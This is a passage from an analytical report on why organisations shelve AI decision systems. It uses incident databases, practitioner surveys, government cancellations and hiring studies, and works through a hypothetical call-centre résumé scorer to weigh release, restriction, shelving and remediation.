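Reports about individual companies can't show which reasons for shelving are common. Three groups of researchers have collected larger sets of cases. Their results seem to disagree, and much of the disagreement comes from where they looked. In one set, drawn from public incidents, nine in ten of the abandoned systems had raised ethical concerns. But people who build AI systems mostly told the same researchers that they dropped projects because they couldn't get them to work.

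### The reasons on record

Chappidi and Singh drew on about 160 publications to sort the reasons for abandoning AI systems into six categories. They applied these categories to the 91 abandoned systems they took from the incident repository's 2,109 entries, and to 17 systems that practitioners described in a survey.

| Kind of reason | Examples | 91 incident cases | 17 survey cases |
|---|---|---|---|
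| Ethical concerns | Discrimination, privacy, misinformation | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | Objections from users, staff or campaigners | 45 or 48 | 8 |
| Legal concerns | Data protection, liability | 37 or 38 | 1 |
| Development problems | Poor data, unmeasurable target, weak performance | 23 or 26 | 14 |
| Organisational dynamics | New priorities, no senior sponsor | 3 or 10 | 9 |
| Lack of resources | Cost, time, expertise | 4 | 9 |

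The table gives two numbers where the paper's text and summary table disagree. They differ greatly only for organisational dynamics. Both versions add up to 200 reasons, or about 2.2 kinds of reason per incident case, so few systems were shelved for a single recorded reason.

Concerns about bias or discrimination came up in 41 of the 91 incident cases of abandoned systems (45%), and concerns about privacy and security were equally common. The paper reports 51% for each because it counts only the 81 cases with ethical concerns. Somebody had raised a concern about bias in each of the 41 cases, but in many of them nobody may have measured a disparity.

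The researchers recruited the survey's 28 respondents through professional networks such as LinkedIn. The respondents' organisations had abandoned 12 of the 17 systems. The other five went ahead although the respondent thought they should have stopped, so not every reason in the survey column ended a project. Respondents also described 23 systems that they considered justified.

Only one of the 12 abandoned projects had raised concerns about discrimination. It was a tool for identifying high-risk labour operations, and its developers also couldn't measure what they wanted to predict. Most of the 17 systems did work such as summarising documents or predicting software faults, where fairness between groups is hardly an issue. The low count for ethical concerns is therefore weak evidence of how often developers drop hiring or lending systems for being unfair.

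A third set of cases comes from governments. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused. The researchers, from the Data Justice Lab, searched public documents and consulted experts, then studied 12 of the cases in depth, interviewing 23 people. Public bodies had stopped 31 of the systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, mainly on facial recognition.

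The most common reason, in 31 of the 61 cases, was the government's own doubt about whether the system was effective. Criticism or protest from civil society played a part in 26 cases, critical media investigations in 24, and legal action in 19. Governments' own concerns about privacy, fairness or bias played a part in 13 cases, critical official reviews in 12, political intervention in 8, procurement or ownership problems in 6, and a company's decision to withdraw its product in 3. Five cases had other reasons.

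This list includes both faults in the systems and the ways people drew attention to them. Some of the newspaper investigations, for example, were about discrimination. Nine of the 19 legal actions were city council votes to ban facial recognition or predictive policing, and Redden and colleagues report that American cities banned facial recognition because of bias and inaccuracy. The count of 13 therefore probably understates how often unfairness mattered.

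### How a public campaign ends a system

Lists of reasons reveal little about how a complaint leads to a decision. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the timelines of 40 systems that critics wanted withdrawn. Owners had abandoned 24 and were still using 16. Most of the 40 belonged to public bodies, and only Amazon's recruiting tool was for hiring.

They describe six phases, which can overlap, repeat or be missing. In discovery, people learn that a system exists or that it may cause harm. In diagnosis, they gather evidence, for example by testing the system or requesting public records. In dissemination, they publicise their findings, and in dialogue, they argue with the owner. In the decision phase, the owner, a court or a legislature decides whether to keep, repair or abandon the system. The last phase, death, covers what follows abandonment.

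Some projects ended much sooner after public exposure than others. The National Eating Disorders Association, a US non-profit, shut down its chatbot Tessa two days after an activist posted examples of its harmful advice. Pittsburgh started a predictive policing pilot in February 2017. The public didn't learn of it until October 2018, when the researchers who ran it published a paper. Students requested records and collected 3,600 signatures, and the city announced in June 2020 that the pilot had ended.

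Johnson and colleagues identified seven conditions that help to explain such differences:

| Condition | What helped critics | What slowed or blocked them |
|---|---|---|
| Who deals with the system | The public uses it directly | An organisation uses it on people who may not know |
| Purpose | The owner states it, so critics can dispute it | The owner leaves it unclear |
| Dependencies | The system stands alone | Other processes rely on it |
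| Public notice | The owner announces it before use | The owner says nothing for months or years |
| Access | Outsiders can test it | Only staff can run it |
| Visibility | News coverage or a viral post | A private settlement with the person who complained |
| Law | A rule bans that kind of system | Critics must argue from older laws in court |

The Missouri case shows how much early notice can matter. The state published its plan to use an algorithm to decide who qualified for home care. Before anyone had lost care, legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to estimate the algorithm's effect on 1,200 patients, and found that many people would lose it. In Idaho, people with disabilities had to sue after an algorithm cut their care budgets, and their lawyers spent about 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on expert advice to win a settlement.

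Given these conditions, outsiders will seldom force a company to stop using a résumé scorer. Applicants don't operate it, often don't know it exists and can't run test files through it, and the employer's hiring process depends on it. A company can therefore learn very little about its scorer from an absence of complaints.

Unlike the other two collections, the study includes systems that survived, so readers can compare outcomes. But the 24 abandoned systems don't imply that 60% of such campaigns succeed, because the researchers chose well-documented cases from a range of fields and counted a system as abandoned if even one of several users had dropped it. They also identified the seven conditions from the timelines without testing them statistically, so some may matter less than they appear to.

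Owners abandoned most of the 24 systems by choice, without being forced to by a court or a new law. Few explained their decision in public, and those that did often cited harm. Johnson and colleagues suspect that some also had reasons they didn't mention, such as financial projections or pressure from shareholders.

### What each collection leaves out

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters that a system's failure must pass before it appears in an incident database. Somebody must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and the database must then pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. The paper's example of a case that would probably not pass is a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that marks down residents of certain postcodes. No borrower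 can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. The lender would then have shelved an unfair decision system that no incident database contains.

The collected cases also overrepresent some companies and stages of work. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) suggests that such databases may also include too few problems found during design and testing, partly because companies don't have to disclose them.

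Filters like these can make a less common reason for shelving projects look like the most common one. In a hypothetical year, companies shelve 1,000 decision systems, 100 for bias and 900 because they work badly or cost too much. If journalists hear about one in five of the biased systems and one in a hundred of the others, they will report on 20 biased systems and 9 others. Anyone who counted the news stories would conclude that bias caused 69% of the decisions, when the true share was 10%.

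Surveys can reveal cancellations that nobody reported, but respondents may not know every reason a project was shelved. An engineer may know that the data were poor but not that the company's lawyers were worried. People who volunteer for a survey on abandoned projects may also differ from those who don't, and some will prefer to describe a technical failure rather than a discriminatory one. With 28 respondents, a few different volunteers could have changed the results considerably.

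Neither method can show what share of unfair systems companies shelve. Researchers would need to know how many systems companies have found unfair, including those they kept, and nobody has collected this data. The closest figures cover AI projects in general. S&P Global (2025), a financial information company, reported that the average organisation scraps 46% of its trial projects before they reach production, and that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives had risen from 17% to 42%. The obstacles it names include cost, privacy and doubts about accuracy. Companies commonly drop AI projects, then, but these figures can't be used as a failure rate for hiring or lending systems, let alone for those that failed a fairness test.

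### Unfairness, exposure or poor performance

The collections contain little clear evidence that unfairness itself ends projects. If it did, owners would stop soon after they learned of it, whether or not outsiders knew. The 41 incident cases that involved bias had all become public, so they cannot show what the owners would have done in private. The 13 cases in which governments had their own concerns about privacy, fairness or bias are better evidence, although most governments would also have expected criticism if they had carried on. Of the 40 systems that Johnson and colleagues studied, 16 were still in use despite public accusations of harm, so a credible complaint is evidently not enough to end a project.

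Publicity and legal exposure better explain the timing of some decisions. Oregon's child welfare agency had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted which children were at risk of maltreatment. In April 2022 the Associated Press reported that tools of this kind could worsen racial disparities, and a US senator immediately questioned the agency about bias. The agency decided to drop the tool about two weeks after the story, though the tool had hardly changed in that time. The government cases show a similar pattern. Critical media coverage played a part in 17 of the 31 cancellations of systems already in use, and an official review or legal challenge played a part in 18.

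Still, owners usually don't abandon a system that attracts publicity. Every entry in the incident repository had attracted some public attention, but only 91 of 2,109 (about 4%) met Chappidi and Singh's definition of abandonment. The true share may be higher, because the researchers found cases by searching the repository's notes on how owners responded, and those notes could be incomplete.

Owners don't seem to be more responsive when they are easy to identify, either. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 entries in a different database, whose editors had labelled 163 reports as responses to an incident. Only five were official statements that the system's developer or user had volunteered. The same organisation had both built and used the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a labelled response. If a clear culprit were enough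 to produce accountability, one would expect the second figure to be higher than the first. This is only indirect evidence about shelving, since a company can respond without withdrawing its system, or withdraw it without responding.

Poor performance or low value is the most plausible explanation for projects that end before any outsider hears of them, since exposure can't account for those. Development problems affected 14 of the 17 survey cases, and all 12 of the projects that organisations abandoned. Doubts about effectiveness were also the leading reason governments shelved projects. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for instance, commissioned an independent evaluation of PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was testing, and used the findings in deciding not to adopt it. Even in the incident repository, where scandals dominate, 23 abandoned systems had performed poorly in a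 pilot or in use.

There are two reasons not to take the performance figures entirely at face value. A system described as ineffective can also be unfair. For example, face-matching software that misidentifies Black people more often is also worse at matching faces. Companies also have an incentive to cite poor performance. A company that says its system didn't work well enough concedes nothing to a plaintiff, and citing cost is similarly safe. Chappidi and Singh note that when Stanford University took its language model Alpaca offline after criticism that it produced misinformation, a spokesperson cited the expense of running it. Companies can also have the opposite incentive, to present the end of an unprofitable product as a matter of principle, as IBM's exit from facial recognition may illustrate.

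Poor performance and low value probably end most of the projects that companies drop before release. After release, publicity and legal pressure often determine when a company withdraws a system, and the publicity is frequently about unfairness. A stronger test would compare systems with similar measured disparities, only some of which became public. None of the three studies could make this comparison, because they had no measurements of disparities.

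### How one defect produces several reasons

The explanations are also hard to separate because they can share a cause. Suppose the call-centre company's old software had no field for foreign diplomas and recorded them as "no qualifications". Of its 2,000 applicants a month, 400 hold a foreign diploma and are on average as capable as the rest. A scorer trained on those files passes 384 of the other 1,600 applicants (24%) but only 16 of the 400 with foreign diplomas (4%).

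This is a severe fairness failure. The impact ratio is 0.17, and the rejected applicants could claim discrimination by national origin. The company also gets worse recruits. With correct records, the scorer would have passed 20% of each group, so 64 places a month go to the wrong people. If 80% of the applicants who lost those places could do the job, compared with 50% of those who took them, the company gets about 19 fewer capable people among the 400 it passes. Once a rejected applicant with ten years' experience tells a reporter what happened, the company faces bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit.

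If the company then cancels the scorer, the recorded reason will depend on the source. An engineer answering a survey would report trouble with the data. The finance director would say the scorer never paid for itself, and an incident database would list discrimination, public criticism and legal concerns. All three accounts would be right, and correcting one field in the records might have prevented all of these problems.

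Real cases follow the same pattern. Chappidi and Singh cite research showing that missing and unbalanced data cause both bias and poor performance in medical software. Poor data can come from a shortage of money or skill. In Italy, the developers of an algorithm for transferring teachers between schools lacked the technical expertise to build it well. As a result, nobody could evaluate it properly, so it was abandoned.

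Having no way to check whether a system's answers are right has a similar effect. One survey respondent's team gave up on software to identify fraudulent cryptocurrency users because it couldn't establish which users were fraudulent. The survey recorded this as a development problem, but without that information the team also couldn't have calculated how often the software flagged honest users in each group, so it couldn't have shown that the software was fair.

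Other defects make a system unfair without making it less useful to the company. A scorer that accurately predicts who will stay twelve months can save the company money while marking women down for avoiding night shifts. If no outsider knew about the disparity, the company's only reasons to stop would be concern for fairness or fear of being found out. An incident database can include such a case only if the disparity becomes known outside the company. The survey could have included one, but all three of its projects with ethical concerns also had development problems, so it has no example of an organisation giving up a working system on ethical grounds alone.

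## Choosing between release, restriction and shelving under pressure to deploy

Few companies have publicly given up a working system because it was unfair, so a company with an unfair system has few examples to follow. Most of the practitioners Chappidi and Singh surveyed described no set process for deciding whether to go ahead with a system. Without such a process, the decision is likely to come up after the test results arrive and shortly before launch, when the people making it have the most to lose by stopping.

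### Deciding in a fixed order

A company should write down its stopping conditions before it tests anything, because a team that wants to launch will find reasons, some of them true, why a disappointing result is good enough. Suppose the call-centre company is about to test the scorer, which will turn out to pass 30% of group A and 21% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.70. The company might decide in advance to cancel the tool if it treats group B worse than the recruiters do, and not to release it fully if the impact ratio is below 0.8 and an affordable repair remains. If the confidence interval includes either limit, the company continues the test.

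The conditions must be possible to meet. Amsterdam asked for certainty that Smart Check would not discriminate, which no test result could have provided. A condition such as "no complaints from applicants" is too easy, since almost any résumé scorer would meet it. Fixed limits can also be arbitrary near the cutoff, because a ratio of 0.79 is hardly different from 0.81. The company can allow exceptions if someone outside the project approves them and writes down why.

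The next step is to measure the human baseline. The company can run the tool for a while without showing recruiters its scores, then calculate the same figures for the recruiters and the tool. If the recruiters pass 30% of group A and 18% of group B, a ratio of 0.60, the tool is less unequal than the process it would replace, even though it fails the four-fifths rule.

That improvement could still be due to chance. If the recruiters and the tool had each judged a different set of 400 people from group B, the 3-point difference would be about 1.1 standard errors, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. With four times as many applicants, the same difference would be about 2.1 standard errors. Having both judge the same people usually measures the difference more precisely, because the comparison doesn't depend on which set had the better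 applicants.

If recruiters will see the scores, the company should also test how recruiters make decisions with them. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects a judge from blame if a released defendant is later arrested for violence. A low score similarly protects a recruiter who rejects a good applicant, so the company can't predict how recruiters will decide with the software by testing each separately.

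The company then lists the remaining repairs with their costs. Its engineers think they can deliver the revised scorer, which passes 25% of group B, in three months for $60,000. With 2,000 applicants a month, 800 of them from group B, the options look like this:

| Option | Group B applicants passed per month | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the recruiters | 144 | 0.60 |
| Use the tool for a random half of applications | 156 | 0.65 |
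| Release the tool now | 168 | 0.70 |
| Release the revised scorer in three months | 200 | 0.83 |

Releasing the tool now, instead of keeping the recruiters until the revision is ready, would let 72 more people from group B pass over the three months. But the team may have less reason to hurry the revision once the tool is live. For each month the revision is late, 32 fewer people from group B would pass, so a delay of two and a quarter months would cancel out that gain.

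The money already spent doesn't belong in this comparison. If the company has put $400,000 into the tool, that money is gone whether or not the tool launches, and only the $60,000 still depends on the decision. People find this hard to accept, particularly the manager who requested the original funding.

One named person, whose pay does not depend on the launch, should have the power to stop the project. A committee can advise, but if it can only comment, the project will go ahead whenever the committee is slow or divided. The company can avoid this by requiring a signature before launch, so the tool stays off by default.

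Finally, the company records its reasons, including the figures, the options it rejected and any dissent. A rejected applicant could use this record in court, especially if it shows that the company knew about a disparity and launched anyway. But without a record, the company will struggle to show that it tested carefully or had a legitimate reason for its choice. In the US, it should record test results for accuracy as well as fairness, so that it can point to a reason unrelated to race.

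### A tool that fails the rule but beats the recruiters

The argument for releasing the 0.70 tool is that, without it, recruiters would pass 24 fewer group B applicants each month. Shelving it would also hold the software to a standard that the company has never applied to its staff, who may be harder to correct. Engineers can fix a fault in a scorer once, and the fix applies to every later applicant. According to research reviewed in *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025), training recruiters to be less biased has worked in laboratory studies, but there is less evidence that it works in real organisations.

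Shelving the system doesn't protect the company from a lawsuit either. The US Supreme Court decided in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that employees can bring disparate impact claims against subjective human judgments as well as formal tests. An impact ratio of 0.60 is harder to defend than one of 0.70.

The argument for shelving is that when many employers use one tool, they may all reject the same qualified people. Suppose recruiters pass 35% of group B's qualified applicants and the tool passes 45%. If a qualified applicant from group B applies to five call centres and five recruiters judge her independently, the chance that all of them reject her is 0.65⁵, or about 12%. If all five use the same tool and it always gives the same answer, the chance is 55%. The tool is fairer on average, but it makes her nearly five times as likely to be rejected for all five jobs. The true difference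 is smaller, because recruiters read the same résumé and may share prejudices, and one vendor's models can differ between jobs. But it could easily matter more than the improvement in the ratio.

The tool also makes a lawsuit easier to bring. A plaintiff has to identify the practice that harmed her, and a single scoring tool is easier to identify than the separate judgments of a dozen recruiters. The company can't defend itself against a disparate impact claim by showing that its recruiters were worse, although that would help it answer a plaintiff who proposed going back to them. Appeals may also become less effective, because a rejected applicant gains little from a second recruiter who sees the score and trusts it.

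The case for release seems stronger when one employer is the tool's only user, because applicants can still apply to competitors that judge them differently. A vendor that supplies most of the call centres in a region should worry more about the same errors recurring across employers. The call-centre company could reasonably choose a restricted release, in which the tool decides a random half of applications for three months while the engineers finish the revision. The tool would switch off automatically on a preset date unless the named person renewed it. This helps group B less than a full release would, but it gives the company a fair comparison with the recruiters and limits the damage if the revision is late.

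### How fair the human process is

All of this assumes that the recruiters are worse than the tool. Studies comparing people with software find that this is often but not always true.

Some of the best-known evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors, which examined New York City judges' decisions on whether to release defendants before trial. The law there required judges to consider the risk that a defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained a model on past cases to predict this risk, and found that judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants it rated riskiest.

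No one knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, which makes it difficult to compare the model fairly with judges. The researchers relied on differences in leniency among judges who heard similar cases. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released and used the model to choose which of them to jail to match a stricter judge's rate. They estimated that following the model could have reduced missed court dates by up to about 25% without jailing more people overall, and while jailing fewer Black and Hispanic defendants. This was a simulation, and Albright's results are a reason to doubt that real judges would have followed the model consistently.

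In hiring, the share of Black and Hispanic applicants selected for interviews depended heavily on the software's design. Li and colleagues used records from a Fortune 500 company recruiting for consulting, financial analysis and data science. Of the applicants its recruiters chose to interview, 9.4% were Black or Hispanic. A conventional model, trained to pick the people most likely to be hired, would have reduced that share to 4.2%. A second model that also gave extra credit to applicants whose chances were harder to predict would have raised it to 24.3%.

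The second model uses interviews to improve its predictions. Suppose two applicants each seem to have a 30% chance of being hired, but the company has interviewed 500 people like the first and only five like the second. The estimate for the second applicant could be far too low, so the model selects her for an interview and learns from the result. This favours groups that the company has rarely interviewed, even though the model wasn't designed to increase diversity. A version without access to race, ethnicity or sex still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had, which matters to US employers because they can't lawfully use those traits.

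Both models also seemed to choose better candidates. The company hired 10% of the people its recruiters had picked for interviews, compared with an estimated 32% for the conventional model and 27% for the exploring one. Li and colleagues estimated the models' rates because the company had never interviewed many of the people the models preferred. Hiring also depends partly on interviewers' judgment. Even so, an employer that replaced its recruiters with the conventional model would have interviewed fewer than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants, and because its results would have improved, it would have had little business reason to notice the problem.

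#### AI interviews

Newer experiments test software that interviews people or scores their interviews. Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* reports the largest, which involved 70,000 applicants for real customer service jobs and is close to the call-centre company's situation. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, applicants were randomly assigned a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire.

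Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) quotes an earlier summary of the results, in which job starts rose by 18% and the number of people still employed after 30 days rose by 17%. Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. Given the choice, 78% of applicants chose the AI interviewer. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that applicants interviewed by AI reported half as much gender discrimination as those interviewed by people, but this measures how applicants felt, not a gap in hiring. People made all the final decisions, so the experiment can't show whether letting software reject applicants would be fair.

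For *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three technology jobs in the US and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to a recorded interview, a live online interview or no interview. Recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews. The AI gave women and under-represented racial minorities higher scores than the recruiters did. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on its scores, and the share of minority applicants was over 7 points higher. Its scores were also at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether applicants would have jobs a year later, and how senior those jobs would be.

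The experiment suggests why the recruiters did worse. Their scores varied with the time of day, and they tended to let the first answer influence how they scored the rest. They also gave most people similar scores, which made it harder to tell good applicants from average ones.

The recorded interview reduced the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, compared with 17 points for a live interview. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete it. If about 40% of people finish, a gap of that size would reduce women's share of the applicant pool from half to about 47%. The AI's scoring probably more than made up for this on the shortlist, but a company that looked only at the scores would not see that women had dropped out at a higher rate.

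*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) found an even higher dropout rate. Its two experiments used an AI interviewer made by micro1, a recruitment platform with which two of the researchers were affiliated. In the first, 1,108 candidates for technical jobs completed the AI interview, and only some recruiters saw its reports. Of the candidates those recruiters shortlisted, 46% passed a final interview with a manager who didn't know about the reports, compared with 29% of the candidates shortlisted by the other recruiters.

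The second experiment added the AI interview to the normal application process for a junior engineering job, and 75% of those invited didn't complete it. The dropout rate was about 1.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. Finalists again passed more often, by 20 percentage points, but there were only 70 of them, so the result could be due to chance without adjusting for differences between candidates. The candidates who moved up most when ranked by AI score instead of résumé score were younger than those who moved down most and had about half as much experience. Nearly all were young, so this is not evidence of unlawful age discrimination, but an employer with older applicants should check for it.

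Software can also help when people still make the decision. In earlier field experiments, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found that giving evaluators the applicants' AI scores closed a gender gap that had disadvantaged women.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found the reverse on another recruitment platform. It compared recruiters searching a database of CVs, software matching candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those from the software alone, and became fairer the more the recruiters deliberated.

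These results may differ because the software used different information. Interview software gathers new evidence about each person, whereas matching software uses the same CVs as the recruiters and may copy past choices. The studies are too few and too different to settle this, but they show that a company can't assume its recruiters are better or worse than a tool without measuring both.

The human baseline can also improve, so a company that compares its tool only with hurried recruiters leaves out the option of giving them more time. Li and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. For 2,000 applicants a month, doubling that time would add about 17 hours of work. Nobody has shown that this would make hiring fairer, but the finding on deliberation suggests it might, and it would cost far less than most software.

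### Why companies release systems that fail

A company could follow every step and still launch a system that failed its fairness requirements, because the people deciding are under pressure. Some of that pressure comes from the volume of applications. Aka and colleagues received 34,493 applications for a single junior job. At 31 seconds each, one recruiter would need almost 300 hours to read them. Applicants increasingly use AI to write their résumés, which makes résumés more numerous and less informative. A manager with that many applications will find it hard to accept another three-month delay to the screening tool.

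Competition adds to the pressure to deploy. In one survey that Aka and colleagues cite, over 90% of employers had adopted some form of AI-assisted hiring. A vendor that holds back its product may lose the sale to a competitor, and applicants are then assessed with the competitor's tool, which may be no fairer. *Why companies are thinking twice about using artificial intelligence* (Vanian, 2021) quotes the technology ethicist Brian Green: "The fear of going out of business trumps the fear of discrimination." The same article shows that executives can resist this pressure. Alex Spinelli, then chief technologist of the software company LivePerson, had cancelled several projects that predicted customers' behaviour from their data. After *Gender Shades* was published, some cosmetics companies paused projects on how makeup would look on different skin because they feared discriminating against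 Black women.

Sometimes a customer wants to go ahead despite a supplier's warning. One practitioner in Chappidi and Singh's survey had warned a client that software for extracting details from leases might output details the leases didn't contain. The client "favored an AI-integrated solution first", and the project went ahead. A supplier can refuse, as Google did with its lending client, but a small firm with one large customer may not be able to afford to lose that business.

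Practitioners interviewed before the current wave of AI products described similar problems inside companies. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many said their employers acted on fairness mainly in response to outside pressure, and that the measures used to judge their work didn't reward efforts to improve fairness. Madaio, Egede and colleagues worked with 33 practitioners at three technology companies for *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022). Business priorities tended to direct these practitioners' testing towards important customers and markets, and not necessarily towards the groups most at risk.

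Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Ethics staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Many had to persuade product teams one by one, at some risk to their own careers. Reviewers in that position have little power to stop a project, because a product manager who disagrees can wait until they give up or move to another team.

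It is hard to say whether this has improved. Companies now have more written policies, but they also release products faster. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments, which people had previously carried out. Meta said human experts would still decide new and complicated cases. Automating routine reviews could give experts more time for difficult ones, but it could also let a team get quick approval for a risky product by describing it as routine.

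Political pressure in the US has also changed direction. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality", and named diversity, equity and inclusion among the ideologies to keep out. Although the order does not forbid testing a résumé scorer for bias, a supplier that wants government contracts may prefer not to advertise such tests, and staff who ask for them may find it harder to get support.

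### How company review boards work

Several large technology companies have set up boards to review risky projects before release, and Microsoft's is among the best documented. A project goes to the company's Sensitive Uses programme if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A hiring or lending system would almost certainly qualify. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* also lists restricted uses, which have specific limits on development or deployment, and unsupported uses, for which the company did not design or test the system.

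According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), employees working on generative AI products answer a short set of factual questions that determine which requirements apply. The process is quick, but it depends on the product team describing its own work accurately, and Microsoft has added quality checks. The Office of Responsible AI advises teams whose projects count as sensitive uses. Above it, a council of senior executives, led by the company's president and its chief technology officer, holds quarterly oversight meetings. Microsoft has also revised its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, which gives employees another option if a reviewer or manager ignores a problem.

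The programme has handled more than 1,900 sensitive cases since 2019, including more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. Nearly 30% of the cases in the latest year involved systems built for particular customers, and about one in ten of those was in financial services. Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features that year.

These figures give the number of cases reviewed but not their outcomes. A total of 450 is consistent with the board refusing 1% of cases, which would have stopped four or five projects, or 20%, which would have stopped 90. Even a low refusal rate would not show that a board was lenient, because product teams may drop their worst ideas before a strict board sees them. To judge a board, an outsider would need to know how many projects it approved unchanged, altered, restricted and refused, and how often senior executives overruled it.

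Most published refusals are isolated examples. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports the company's claim that it has declined to build and deploy certain AI applications. In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said it had turned down a Californian police agency that wanted to run face scans on people whom officers stopped. Microsoft had concluded that errors would lead officers to hold women and minorities for questioning too often. The Reuters investigation that revealed Google's lending decision also reported that IBM had rejected a client's request for an advanced facial-recognition system. These cases show that company reviews can stop a sale, at least when the risk is obvious and the customer is not essential. Because companies chose which cases to disclose or reporters found them, they can't show how a board treats a profitable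 product with an impact ratio of 0.70.

A smaller company can get most of the benefit of an executive council by appointing a reviewer from outside the project, keeping the tool off until that person approves it, and letting the reviewer go directly to the chief executive if the product team disagrees. If the reviewer hasn't stopped or changed a project in several years, the company should find out why.

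### Whether weaker federal enforcement changes the decision

US federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing unintended discrimination, so a company might conclude that it can release a tool it would once have held back. If the EEOC were its only concern, the 0.70 tool would look much safer in 2026 than it did in 2024.

The saving is smaller than it appears, because applicants and state attorneys general can still sue, and federal policy may change while the tool is in use. A three-year contract that starts in January 2027 will outlast the current presidential term by about a year. In *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010), the Supreme Court held that applicants can challenge an employer's later use of a discriminatory practice even if they missed the deadline for challenging its adoption. An employer still using the scorer in 2029 therefore can't defend itself by saying it adopted the scorer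 when the federal government wasn't enforcing the rule.

Discarding live applicants' results carries legal risk, which is another reason to settle the stopping conditions early. Weaker enforcement doesn't change how many capable people the tool rejects, or what the company could gain by hiring them.

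## Withdrawing a system and setting terms for its return

Suppose the call-centre company had released the scorer with its impact ratio of 0.70, and the person with the power to stop it did so six months later. An engineer could switch it off in minutes, but it would already have assessed 12,000 people and rejected 8,832 of them, and someone would still have to screen 2,000 new applications each month.

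### Stopping new decisions

The company first has to find every place where its staff or other software use the scores. Rejection emails may be waiting in a queue, a scheduling program may offer interview slots in order of score, and old scores may still appear beside applicants' files. The company should hold the emails. It should also hide the scores, because a recruiter who has seen an applicant's low score will find it hard to read her file with an open mind. A vendor may also have customers running copies that it can't switch off.

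The company also needs another way to make the decisions. When a court struck down the algorithm that set home-care hours in Arkansas, officials scrambled to devise a new process and train human assessors. Johnson and colleagues advise owners to budget for a back-up before release and to limit how many other processes depend on the system.

The call-centre company can go back to using recruiters if it still employs them. But they passed even fewer people from group B than the scorer did, so this would not solve the fairness problem. If the company had kept recruiters deciding a random half of the applications, it would now have a working alternative and know how fair it was.

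### Finding the people already affected

If group B had passed at the same rate as group A, 1,440 of its 4,800 applicants would have got through in those six months, instead of 1,008. The totals don't identify which applicants should have received the 432 missing passes. In the US, rereading only group B's files could be disparate treatment, because it would give a second chance to only one race or sex. It is safer to review everyone the scorer rejected, or everyone the faulty input marked down. At 31 seconds each, a first look at all 8,832 rejected files would take about 76 hours, or two weeks of one recruiter's time.

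Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who abandoned a system after release did not reconsider its past decisions. As far as the researchers could tell, nobody re-screened rejected résumés, and Oregon did not reopen the child welfare investigations it had closed. There were a few exceptions. UK exam boards withdrew the A-level grades an algorithm had assigned in 2020 and replaced them with teachers' assessments, and a settlement in Idaho restored the home-care budgets that an algorithm had cut.

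The exam boards and Idaho each had an earlier assessment to go back to. An employer usually doesn't, and by the time it withdraws a system, someone else has the job. It can offer rejected applicants a new review and a place in the next round of interviews, or it can pay them compensation, which is rare. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family that an algorithm had falsely accused of benefits fraud. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs, but nothing to hundreds of others who had lost care in the same way.

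Without a letter, most of the 8,832 people would have no way to learn that their rejection was faulty. The letter also tells them they might have a claim, and a company's lawyers may object to that risk, which is real. But an interview offered promptly may satisfy someone who would otherwise sue.

### Keeping evidence and deleting data

A company that withdraws a system has reasons both to delete the system's data and to keep it. The GDPR forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and the EU's AI Act lets a vendor hold data on ethnicity for bias testing only until it has corrected the bias. But the same data may be the best evidence of whom the system treated worse.

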